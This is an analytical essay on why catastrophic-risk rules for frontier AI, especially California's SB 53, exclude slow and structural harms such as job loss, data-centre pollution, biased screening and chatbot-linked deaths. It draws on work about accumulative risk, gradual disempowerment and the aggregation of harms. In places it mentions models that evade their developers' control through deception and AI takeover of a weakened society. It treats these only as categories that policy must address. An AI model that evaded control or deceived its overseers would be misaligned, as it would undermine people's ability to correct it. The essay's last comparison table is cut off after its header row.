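# Why catastrophic AI risk rules leave out slow and structural harms

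## Which AI harms count as catastrophic

Since 2023, governments and AI developers have written separate rules for the most capable AI models. Most of these rules deal with catastrophic risk, and they treat a catastrophe as a sudden event, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, that kills many people or destroys a great deal of property. They mostly leave out harms that build up slowly or fall much harder on some groups than on others, such as job losses, inequality, discrimination and a decline in public knowledge. Critics think this is a serious mistake, while defenders say the scope is narrow on purpose. The rules also have no common definition of "catastrophic risk". Each law or company policy lists its own outcomes, so a harm that counts under one may not count under another.

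### Frontier models and the rules for them

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data so that it can serve many different tasks, like the language models behind chatbots. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by two dozen researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, gave the term an early policy definition: highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Its examples included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception. The researchers chose the word "could" because they wanted developers to take precautions before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. They also left out narrow systems, even lethal ones. They thought a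 model built only to find toxic compounds, for example, should face its own targeted law.

It is hard to check whether a model could be dangerous, so legislators have mostly used the computing power that goes into training as a proxy. California's frontier model law, SB 53, sets its threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training as well as the first (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ as its default. Developers can estimate this figure before training starts, but they can't predict most dangerous capabilities that early. The proxy may become less reliable, though. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warned that as training gets more efficient, a model may need less computing power to become capable of catastrophic harm.

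Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for writing separate rules for AI, even though regulators already inspect cars, medicines and banks. First, dangerous capabilities can appear without anyone having designed them, and testers can miss them. Second, once a developer has released a model for general use, stopping people from misusing it is difficult. Third, models spread, and someone who downloads or steals one can run it without the developer's safeguards. Waiting for a finished product with a known use would therefore mean acting late, so they argued that regulators should intervene at every stage from development onwards.

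Governments also had to decide when to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of an assessment that governments initiated at the first AI safety summit in 2023, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Acting early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed. Rules that make developers test and disclose are an obvious compromise, since they produce evidence without stopping development.

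The typical rules have three parts. The first is testing, in which evaluators check whether a model can do specific dangerous things and "red teams" try to get past its safeguards as an attacker would. The second is a published policy, called a frontier safety framework, in which a developer names the capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The third is incident reporting, so that a government hears about serious failures soon after the developer does.

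Most of what California's SB 53 requires began as voluntary practice. *What is California's AI safety law?*, an explainer from the American think tank Brookings, describes the law as an attempt to turn years of corporate promises into public accountability. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), SB 53 was the first US state statute aimed at frontier developers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework, comply with it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law sets no safety standard, so each developer chooses its own thresholds and explains them. A developer that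 breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the legal meaning of a violation remains unclear.

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, alongside a voluntary code of practice (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026). Developers of the most capable models can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office their safety and security frameworks and reports of serious incidents.

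Nearly all of these duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the framework's thresholds and the assessments that a developer must summarise also concern catastrophic risk. A developer need not test for or write about a harm outside the definition, and will rarely have to report it. The EU's equivalent term, systemic risk, is wider and covers risks to fundamental rights and society as a whole.

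### Diffuse harm and structural harm

Writers on this subject often run two ideas together. One concerns how a harm is spread, and the other how it comes about.

A diffuse harm is spread over many people or a long time rather than occurring in a single event. One example is the harm from the exhaust of gas turbines that power a data centre. The turbines have a known owner and location, and a regulator could order the owner to switch them off, but the damage is slightly worse health among thousands of people downwind over years.

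A structural harm comes from the way institutions, markets and many actors interact, rather than from any single actor or act. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives an example from nuclear strategy. Deterrence depends on each side knowing that it could still retaliate after a first strike. Suppose AI makes it much easier to process surveillance data, and a state learns to track missiles and submarines that its rival had thought safe. In a crisis, the rival now has a reason to escalate first, even if its aims are purely defensive. A war could then start without anyone misusing the AI or the AI malfunctioning, and the fighting might not involve AI at all.

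That war would be a structural harm but not a diffuse one, because it would be sudden and enormous. The turbine exhaust is the opposite case, diffuse but not structural. Many of the disputed harms are both, which is probably why people confuse the two ideas. For example, a gradual loss of jobs across an economy has no specific date or culprit.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the nuclear case to argue against sorting AI risks into only two categories, misuse and accident, as most analysts did by 2019. Misuse meant that a person used AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, as when a fraudster clones a voice. Accident meant that a system behaved in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, and so lead to policies that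 restrict the malicious user or make the engineer more careful. They proposed adding a third perspective, structure, to examine how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people act.

Their historical example was the European railways before 1914. According to one prominent account of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as intended, and nobody had to misuse them for this to happen. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

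In a second case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that jerky braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but the next team would have faced the same pressure.

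One rough way to tell whether a risk is structural is to ask whether it would have fallen much if one person or company had behaved differently. The risk of an accident or misuse usually would have, but a structural risk would have stayed about the same because someone else in the same position would have faced the same incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

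Accidents, misuse and structural risks overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on their article, treats structure as a perspective that can be applied to any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, the Uber crash is an accident with structural causes, and it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is "structural". The post also describes a smaller group of risks that can occur without anyone being malicious or incompetent, and these are structural harms in the strict sense. The label also affects who gets the blame. Rohin Shah, commenting under another post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. This matters for legislation because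 a legal duty has to be imposed on someone.

Definitions of catastrophe have largely kept to two older categories, misuse and accident. Anderljung and colleagues described the harms of frontier models as "resulting from intentional misuse or accident". The findings that open SB 53 refer to catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions". Anthropic's first safety framework, published in 2023, defined catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model" and named two sources, misuse and a model's own autonomous behaviour. All three trace harm to something a model does or something a person does with it.

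Structural harms do not happen at a single moment, and they are also hard to test for. An evaluator can check whether a model will explain how to grow a pathogen, but no test of a single model can show what happens to an occupation when thousands of firms adopt that model in the same few years. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) made this complaint about Anthropic's wording in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*. She argued that several models could each stay below the threshold and together exceed it, and that "directly caused" excludes cases in which AI contributes through a long chain of events, such as by fueling an arms race. She has also argued that slow harms can add up to a catastrophe.

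Officials and others who survey AI risk regularly include structural harm, but the definitions that trigger a developer's duties seldom include it. The Assembly committee's analysis listed three categories of risk from the 2025 edition of the international report: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which include labour disruption and environmental damage. The findings in the bill it was analysing name only the first two. The 2026 edition of the report still covers labour markets and human autonomy, as risks that result from widespread deployment of AI. It dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, and its stated aim is to complement the work of other bodies that study those subjects. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report drafted mainly in Beijing, puts structural risks in a separate category from catastrophic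 ones and describes their effects on employment and education as accumulating gradually.

### Four harms on the edge of the definitions

Four harms make the boundary easier to see:

- Companies use AI for white-collar work and employ fewer people to do it, until whole occupations shrink without any one employer having caused the decline.
- The turbines and generators that power data centres pollute the air that people nearby breathe.
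- A person in distress confides in a chatbot, sometimes for weeks, and then dies, often by suicide, and the family holds the product partly responsible.
- Software that screens applicants, for a job or a flat, turns away members of one group more often than equally qualified people outside it.

Only job loss is strictly structural. The Assembly committee classes biased screening as a malfunction, so a definition built on accident and misuse would not exclude it because of its cause, but the harm from each refusal is small. The chatbot deaths are sudden and each is linked to an identifiable product, but they happen one at a time, and California's law counts only deaths that arise from a single incident. Pollution also has a known source, but it comes from the equipment that runs a model and would be the same whatever the model wrote.

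### The dispute

Critics argue that whoever defines catastrophic harm decides whose losses count. Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that the notion of risk itself carries dominant assumptions about "whose interests matter the most" and excludes marginalised groups. Kasirzadeh sees the same problem in numerical thresholds, because someone must have the authority to say how many deaths make a catastrophe, and a developer has a motive to argue for a high figure. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should cover all harms from AI, including bias and loss of privacy, partly because its boundary affects which researchers politicians listen to.

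Defenders give four reasons for a narrow scope. People who disagree about most other AI policy can agree on a short list of extreme outcomes. Regulators and testers can measure what is on the list by checking a model for a particular dangerous capability and counting deaths and losses afterwards. Other laws, such as those on employment, discrimination and pollution, cover the rest, and Anderljung and colleagues presented frontier regulation as "one part of a broader policy portfolio". Finally, some harms cannot be undone, so precautions must be taken before they happen. The World Internet Conference likewise recommends testing before deployment where consequences are hard to reverse, and monitoring with early adjustment where effects accumulate.

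## The argument that slow harms can add up to a catastrophe

People who want the definition of catastrophe to include slow harms may be making a prediction or a moral judgement, and many make both. The prediction is that slow harms could build up until a society collapses or its people permanently lose control of it. If so, a rule meant to prevent catastrophe has to deal with them. The moral judgement is that harms such as losing work or breathing dirty air, if they affect enough people, deserve as much attention as a catastrophe even if society carries on. Someone can accept one and reject the other. For example, evidence that societies recover well from shocks would weaken only the prediction. The moral judgement would be weakened instead by a good argument that small harms to many people don't add up morally to a large one.

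### From many small failures to a collapse

The prediction usually concerns existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can never recover. Most writers have pictured this as sudden. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh calls this decisive risk. The best-known example is a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers, factories and power grids because each helps it make more paperclips, and every gain makes it harder to stop. The disaster has one cause, and nothing in the surrounding world resists it effectively.

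Kasirzadeh's alternative, accumulative risk, starts with many ordinary AI systems that each do limited damage. The damage spreads through the connections between the economy, politics and the military, and disruptions from different sources make one another worse. Meanwhile society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new shock is more likely to add to the instability than to prompt a repair. Eventually a modest trigger is enough to cause a collapse. She compares the process to greenhouse gases, where emissions that each seem negligible together change the climate. The argument depends most on the claim about self-correction, because if societies kept repairing the damage as it came, the harms would stay small.

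To show how the parts could fit together, she imagines the world in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, and criminals break into homes through smart fridges and mirrors. Governments watch their citizens, who have started to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Civilisation survives all of this until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets crash. People who no longer trust officials or each other riot, and governments with crises at home can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars.

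The trigger in this story is a large cyberattack, which narrow definitions of catastrophe already cover. A defender of those definitions could say that preventing the attack would have prevented the collapse. But Kasirzadeh's theory suggests that something else would soon have triggered a collapse in a society this fragile. Still, the scenario is a thought experiment with invented figures, so it can't be used to estimate how likely such a collapse is.

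She considers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread fast, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She thinks this complexity is a reason to build monitoring systems that look for early warnings and critical thresholds, but she leaves identifying the thresholds to later work. This is a serious gap for legislators, who need to specify when a legal duty begins.

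In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales says more about how a society might lose its ability to cope. He assumes a fairly moderate future in which no single actor dominates the world, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI agent has limitless ambitions. In his model, AI causes several distinct harms that together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and the total causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe.

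He supports the claim about interaction with four mechanisms:

- Unemployment and inequality create a group of frustrated people who want to join the elite, can't, and try to overthrow it with popular support.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and patience, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act have less reason to.
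- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is going wrong.

Each mechanism leaves a society less able to deal with every other harm. This directly challenges narrow scope, because the harms a law leaves out can worsen the harms it covers. Even someone who worries only about sudden disasters would then have a reason to care about slow harms. A biological attack would probably kill more people in a country whose health service was already exhausted and whose citizens had stopped believing official advice. Bales makes a similar point about AI takeover. A system that would fail to seize control of a healthy society might succeed in one that had already handed most decisions to AI and could no longer organise a response.

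Bales claims only that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to study. He focuses on how things could go badly, as engineers do when they plan for a space mission's failure. He admits that harms could also interact in helpful ways. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. He expects the bad interactions to dominate in the worst cases, which is reasonable but leaves open how common those cases are.

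### Losing influence without a collapse

A society could also lose control of its future while daily life continues and the economy grows. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think the second protection matters more, but is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

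The paper uses coffee as an example. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because customers have money, and customers have money mostly because somebody needs their work. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Governments likewise need taxpayers, officials to carry out their policies, and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which has limited the damage they could do before dying out.

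Suppose AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most of these jobs. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't. As wages shrink, so does the share of the economy that responds to what ordinary people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, like "rentier states" that live on oil revenue. And an ideology that AI systems spread could survive even if it ruined the people who believed it.

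Attempts to fix one part may weaken another. The obvious remedy for falling wages, taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, would make people depend on the state for their income just as the state was ceasing to depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people are rich but have little say over where society is going, and an extreme one, in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

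*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that this could begin while humans still have their jobs. It argues that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects different values from that of people working on their own, economically important work may drift away from human values even with a human nominally in charge of it.

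Every AI system in this account could be doing exactly what its owner asked, and a definition of catastrophe based on deaths and damage might not apply until very late. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring society-wide warning signs, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. No single developer controls any of these, so it is hard to see how a duty on developers could be tied to them.

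The argument also depends on the loss being permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between surviving humans having lost meaningful influence and their having no realistic way to regain it. Heavy dependence on AI need not lead to either. The second is much harder to establish, since countries have lost their democracies and later recovered them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it could take away the means of recovery. Strikes don't work if nobody needs the strikers, and a revolution is unlikely to succeed against an army with no human soldiers to change sides.

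### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises both of these gradual scenarios for leaving out politics. He says they show a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition, and that they include feedback that makes matters worse but ignore feedback that would slow the process down.

He thinks several social mechanisms are missing. People respond to what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true, just as depositors can bring down a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. These beliefs can turn into movements. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. The workers AI threatens now are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

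The European Union has stricter AI laws and a stronger tradition of social protection than the United States, so it may absorb job losses with less conflict. Because countries differ in this way, Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. Early choices can also fix a technology's course for a long time, as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 did for the width of railway tracks. Some people will grow attached to AI companions while others will resent systems that restrict them, and he imagines these groups becoming "AI-loyalists" and anti-AI radicals. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become powerful enough to change how AI develops.

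The papers he criticises already contain part of a reply. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and mentions corrective feedback that may eventually fail to contain a crisis. She also describes citizens resisting surveillance, although in her account the government reacts by watching them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and work together to stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that an automated security force could predict protests and shut them down. Where countries differ, they expect those that hold back to fall behind, which would leave the most powerful economies in the places where people had the least influence. So the charge that the papers consider only one kind of feedback is too strong. A fairer criticism is that they consider resistance but assume rather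 quickly that it will lose.

Much depends on whether effective protest comes before automated policing, and neither side settles this. People tend to protest when they lose their jobs, and at that stage a government may still need human soldiers and taxpayers. Protests that succeed then might prevent the automated police state from ever existing. If automated policing comes first, the pessimists have a much stronger case. The machine-breakers of 1811 are a difficult precedent for Jedlička, because they organised and the state still put them down with ordinary human troops. He accepts that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct effect. His point about early choices could also help the pessimists, because it explains why a country might find its dependence on AI hard to reverse.

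Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, that suppressing the unrest might entrench the existing order, and that past success at avoiding technological traps doesn't guarantee future success. He expects conflict, but if slow harms led to a revolution or a war, they would still have led to a catastrophe. His critique is a good reason to doubt any single smooth path to disaster, and it adds successful reform to the possible outcomes, but I don't think it removes the basic worry.

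Accepting the worry doesn't settle what a law on frontier models should cover. Kasirzadeh recommends different institutions for the two kinds of risk. For decisive risk, she wants central control of advanced AI development, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risk, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system. A defender of narrow scope could therefore accept her entire prediction and say that labour and election regulators should handle the slow harms. That is a fair answer where such regulators exist, have the necessary powers and talk to one another. Kasirzadeh objects that they mostly work in isolation, so harms can build up in the gaps between them.

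### Harms that are bad enough already

Slow harms can matter morally even if nobody predicts that they will lead to collapse. Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply a simple version of this judgement to AI safety research, where they would rank each project by how much harm it is likely to prevent. A field that admits only catastrophic risks automatically gives other work lower priority, however much good that work would do. Some people worry that a broader field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would keep its priority if it deserved it, though they suspect it would not. They also point out that apparently separate harms can have the same cause. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. Their argument is about a research field, however. A legal definition also determines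 who has to pay penalties, so legislators have an extra reason to keep it short.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson had made a related argument in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science*. They thought the technical research agenda was too narrow to deal with either current or future dangers, and wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. At the time, Britain was preparing the first AI safety summit, and large AI companies said they were investing heavily in safety research but were cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their existing products.

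Political philosophy helps explain why a harm can be unjust even when nobody in particular caused it. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Iris Marion Young describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. The flats she can afford are far from her job, so she spends her savings on a car. She then finds a flat but can't pay the deposit, so she faces homelessness. The people she deals with have obeyed the law, and most have treated her decently. Young calls this structural injustice, where the normal, accepted behaviour of many people puts some groups at risk of deprivation while giving others opportunities.

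A translator could end up in Sandy's position if every agency in her city adopted the same AI model. Young's theory supports the translator's claim that something unjust has happened, but it doesn't support making one developer liable. Young thought blame suits cases with an identifiable wrongdoer. For structural injustice, she proposed that everyone who takes part in the process shares a responsibility to work together to change it, which seems closer to labour policy than to a safety test.

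Rob Nixon, a literary scholar, was more interested in why people overlook such harms. His *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011) is about damage that happens gradually and out of sight, such as oil pollution in the Niger Delta or the poisons that remain after a war. Most people don't think of it as violence. News coverage and politics favour spectacular events, and the victims of slow violence are often poor, so they have little power to draw attention to it. The exhaust from a data centre's turbines fits his description closely. If he is right, a law that applies only to sudden events repeats a bias that legislators should correct.

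Neither Young nor Nixon says how much slow harm is as bad as a catastrophe. One way to set a threshold is to count the people affected. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and their examples include mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies. This definition can include slow harms, but a headcount alone doesn't specify how badly each person must be harmed. Comparing a minor illness with a death requires a way to add up harms of different severity.

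### Adding up small harms

Suppose that pollution takes one healthy day from each of 100 million people, a total of about 274,000 years of healthy life. Suppose also that an attack kills 50 people who would each have lived another 40 years, a total of 2,000 years. By this measure the pollution is 137 times as bad as the attack, and it would be as bad as the attack even if it affected only 730,000 people. Public health researchers often make calculations like this. The method assumes that a lost day matters equally no matter who loses it, so taking 40 years from one person is no worse than taking one day from each of 14,600 people.

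Many philosophers reject that assumption. T. M. Scanlon gives a counterexample in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment at a television station has fallen on Jones, a worker there, and he is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, his colleagues would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should do so immediately, no matter how many people are watching. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing part of a match. The viewers' annoyance may add up to a huge total, but nobody experiences that total. Similarly, nobody in the pollution example loses more than a day, whereas each of the 50 victims loses decades.

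Never adding harms together would have strange results, so many people who agree about Jones prefer limited aggregation. On this view, numbers matter only among harms serious enough to compare with the worst one at stake. Scanlon himself was open to the idea that saving one life might not take priority over saving very many people from blindness or paralysis. In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve suggests that a harm is serious enough if someone could permissibly avoid it herself instead of saving a stranger's life. She could let a stranger die to keep a limb, for example, but not to avoid a headache. Losing a single healthy day presumably fails this test, and if so, no number of lost days could outweigh the 50 deaths.

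Legislators don't apply this reasoning consistently. Definitions of catastrophe often count very large financial losses as well as deaths, and a billion-dollar loss might be ten dollars from each of 100 million people.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a hypothetical case in which a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the current running through a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that any one button makes, but together the torturers cause terrible pain. Parfit concludes that people can act wrongly by contributing to a serious harm even if nobody could perceive any one person's contribution.

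Parfit's example shows that we should consider everything a person suffers, from all sources, before we call her complaint small. If the pollution took a day of healthy life from the same 100 million people every month for thirty years, each would lose almost a full year. Parfit's example doesn't refute Scanlon, because each victim in it is in agony and has a very strong complaint.

Averages can also mislead by hiding how a loss is distributed. The same 274,000 years could mean that about 6,850 people die 40 years early and everyone else loses nothing. Air pollution is partly like this, since it raises many people's risk of heart and lung disease and kills some of them. Those who die have as strong a complaint as the victims of an attack, and there are far more of them. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge such cases by the small risk everyone faced beforehand or by the deaths that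 followed. Considering only the small risk seems hard to defend when we can be nearly certain that thousands will die and just don't know who.

The objection to adding up small harms therefore applies to only some of the disputed AI harms. It has some force against counting the coughs and lost days that turbine exhaust causes, but not against counting the early deaths from exhaust or the chatbot deaths, because a death is not a small harm. It also has some force when software rejects a job applicant once. But if many employers use the same software, it may reject her dozens of times and leave her without work, for reasons no single employer can see. Discrimination can also wrong someone even when it does her little harm.

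Someone whose occupation disappears may lose her income, her home and the skill she spent twenty years acquiring. Voorhoeve's test suggests that losing a livelihood in this way is serious enough to weigh against a death, since few people would say that she must give up her occupation for good to save one stranger. Limited aggregation would then allow enough lost livelihoods to outweigh 50 deaths, although it doesn't determine how many that would take.

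## California's law and the single-incident requirement

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill also written by State Senator Scott Wiener. Most of SB 53's duties depend on its definition of catastrophic risk, which has several conditions. A harm must meet all of them, so it can far exceed the law's death threshold and still fall outside the definition.

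### The parts of the definition

According to the full text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a large loss. That work includes developing, storing, using and deploying the model. The loss can be human, with more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or financial, with over $1 billion of property damaged or lost. It must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

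- It gives someone expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law counts only bodily harm and property losses. Someone who loses a career, or who can no longer tell real news from fake, has usually suffered neither. But the law defines property broadly, as "tangible or intangible", so stolen bank deposits and trade secrets probably count. It leaves "serious injury" undefined, so a lawyer could argue that the phrase includes severe psychiatric illness.

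The law doesn't define "incident" either. The single-incident requirement probably applies to deaths as well as property losses. Someone might argue that it restricts only property losses, because it comes directly after the word "property", and that deaths can accumulate over many events. But the list of things the model must do is part of the same phrase, so under that reading the list wouldn't apply to deaths either, and almost any way in which a model contributed to 51 deaths would count. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which analysed the bill just before the final votes, applied the requirement to both deaths and property.

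The single-incident requirement can include a slow harm if it has one origin. If a terrorist released an engineered virus that killed people for three years, every death would still arise from one release. The requirement excludes harms with many separate origins, even if each victim dies suddenly.

The list of conduct also excludes almost all structural harm in the strict sense, because such harm requires no misbehaviour. For example, when an insurance company replaces its claims staff with a model that processes claims well, the model has done nothing on the list.

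California's phrase "materially contribute" is much broader than Anthropic's "directly caused." A model could qualify by supplying one missing step to a bomb-maker who did everything else. Kasirzadeh's objection to Anthropic's phrase therefore applies less strongly to California's wording, although the law's other conditions still exclude most of the long causal chains she had in mind.

Four exclusions narrow the definition further. It leaves out risks from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model, and harm involving a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares does not count as a loss of property. The law also exempts lawful activity of the federal government, including activity that could cause structural harm. If the US government lawfully used AI to track a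 rival's submarines, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example, the added risk of nuclear war would not count as catastrophic under SB 53.

The definition also limits the law's protection for whistleblowers. Employees who assess safety risks are protected when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if their employer has broken no law. If they found that a model was making lonely users more dependent on it, they would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers only suspected violations.

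### Lost jobs, biased screening and chatbot deaths

The law's limits on which losses count are enough to exclude job loss. Future wages are not property in the ordinary sense, and most workers have no legal right to keep their jobs. Job loss would also fail the other conditions, because thousands of employers make separate decisions and use the model only for the work they bought it to do.

Biased screening also doesn't cause the kind of loss the law covers, because a rejected applicant has suffered no bodily injury and has lost nothing she already owned. It might meet the single-incident requirement, since one faulty update could make a model reject thousands of people on the same day. But the law's list of conduct doesn't include discrimination, even where discrimination is illegal.

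Deaths linked to chatbots are harder to classify. The law counts deaths, but each one follows from a different person's conversations, so 51 deaths would normally be 51 incidents. A family's lawyer could argue that the incident was the release of a defective version of the model, but would then have to show that the model had done something on the law's list. California treats deliberately encouraging a suicide as a separate felony from murder, and SB 53 doesn't mention that felony.

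Wiener raised this case himself at a hearing on 11 September 2025. He called a child's suicide after such conversations "catastrophic for that family", and then said it "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill" (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

His uncertainty makes the most sense for the reporting rules. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even if only one person dies. If a chatbot encouraged a suicide despite its developer's efforts to prevent this, someone could call that a loss of control. But the law doesn't define the phrase, and AI researchers generally use it for systems that escape human oversight. A developer would therefore have a good argument against reporting the death.

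### Pollution from data centres

Air pollution is the clearest example of why the number of deaths alone doesn't determine whether a harm qualifies. In *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside and Caltech estimated the public health effects of US data centres. They calculated the pollutants from backup generators and from the power plants that supply the electricity, then used a US Environmental Protection Agency model to estimate where the pollution would travel and how much illness it would cause. They projected as many as 1,300 premature deaths a year by 2030.

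That is 26 times the casualty figure in SB 53. The estimate covers every data centre in the country, though, including many that have nothing to do with frontier AI. The deaths are also statistical, so researchers can estimate how many people will die early, but nobody can identify which people would have lived longer without the data centres. Still, a developer responsible for only 4% of the pollution would account for 52 deaths a year, which is above SB 53's figure.

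Suppose one developer did reach that share by training and running a single frontier model. The risk would be foreseeable, since researchers have published projections of it, and developing and using the model would contribute materially to more than 50 deaths. The harm would therefore meet those parts of the definition.

The pollution fails the single-incident requirement because it comes from many sites over a whole year. It also fails the conduct requirement because the model has not helped anyone build a weapon, committed a crime or escaped control. Legislators who wanted to include pollution would have to change both conditions, since lowering the casualty figure, even to one death, would not be enough.

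The public health harms don't meet the property threshold either. Han, Ren and colleagues put the total cost at nearly $20 billion a year, but illness and missed work are not damage to property.

One argument for a narrow scope is that pollution belongs under air-quality law, which already requires permits for large generators and turbines. The argument is strong because the source has a known owner and regulators know how to measure its emissions. Existing limits may still be too weak, since the projection suggests that many people could die even if every operator had a permit. But SB 53 would be an odd way to address this, because it could make developers publish an assessment of the deaths, while an air-quality regulator can order them to install filters.

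### How the definition changed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "critical harm" instead of catastrophic risk and had no single-incident requirement. Its list of critical harms ended with other grave harms to public safety and security of similar severity. A July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a version of SB 53 that fell between SB 1047 and the final law.

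| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
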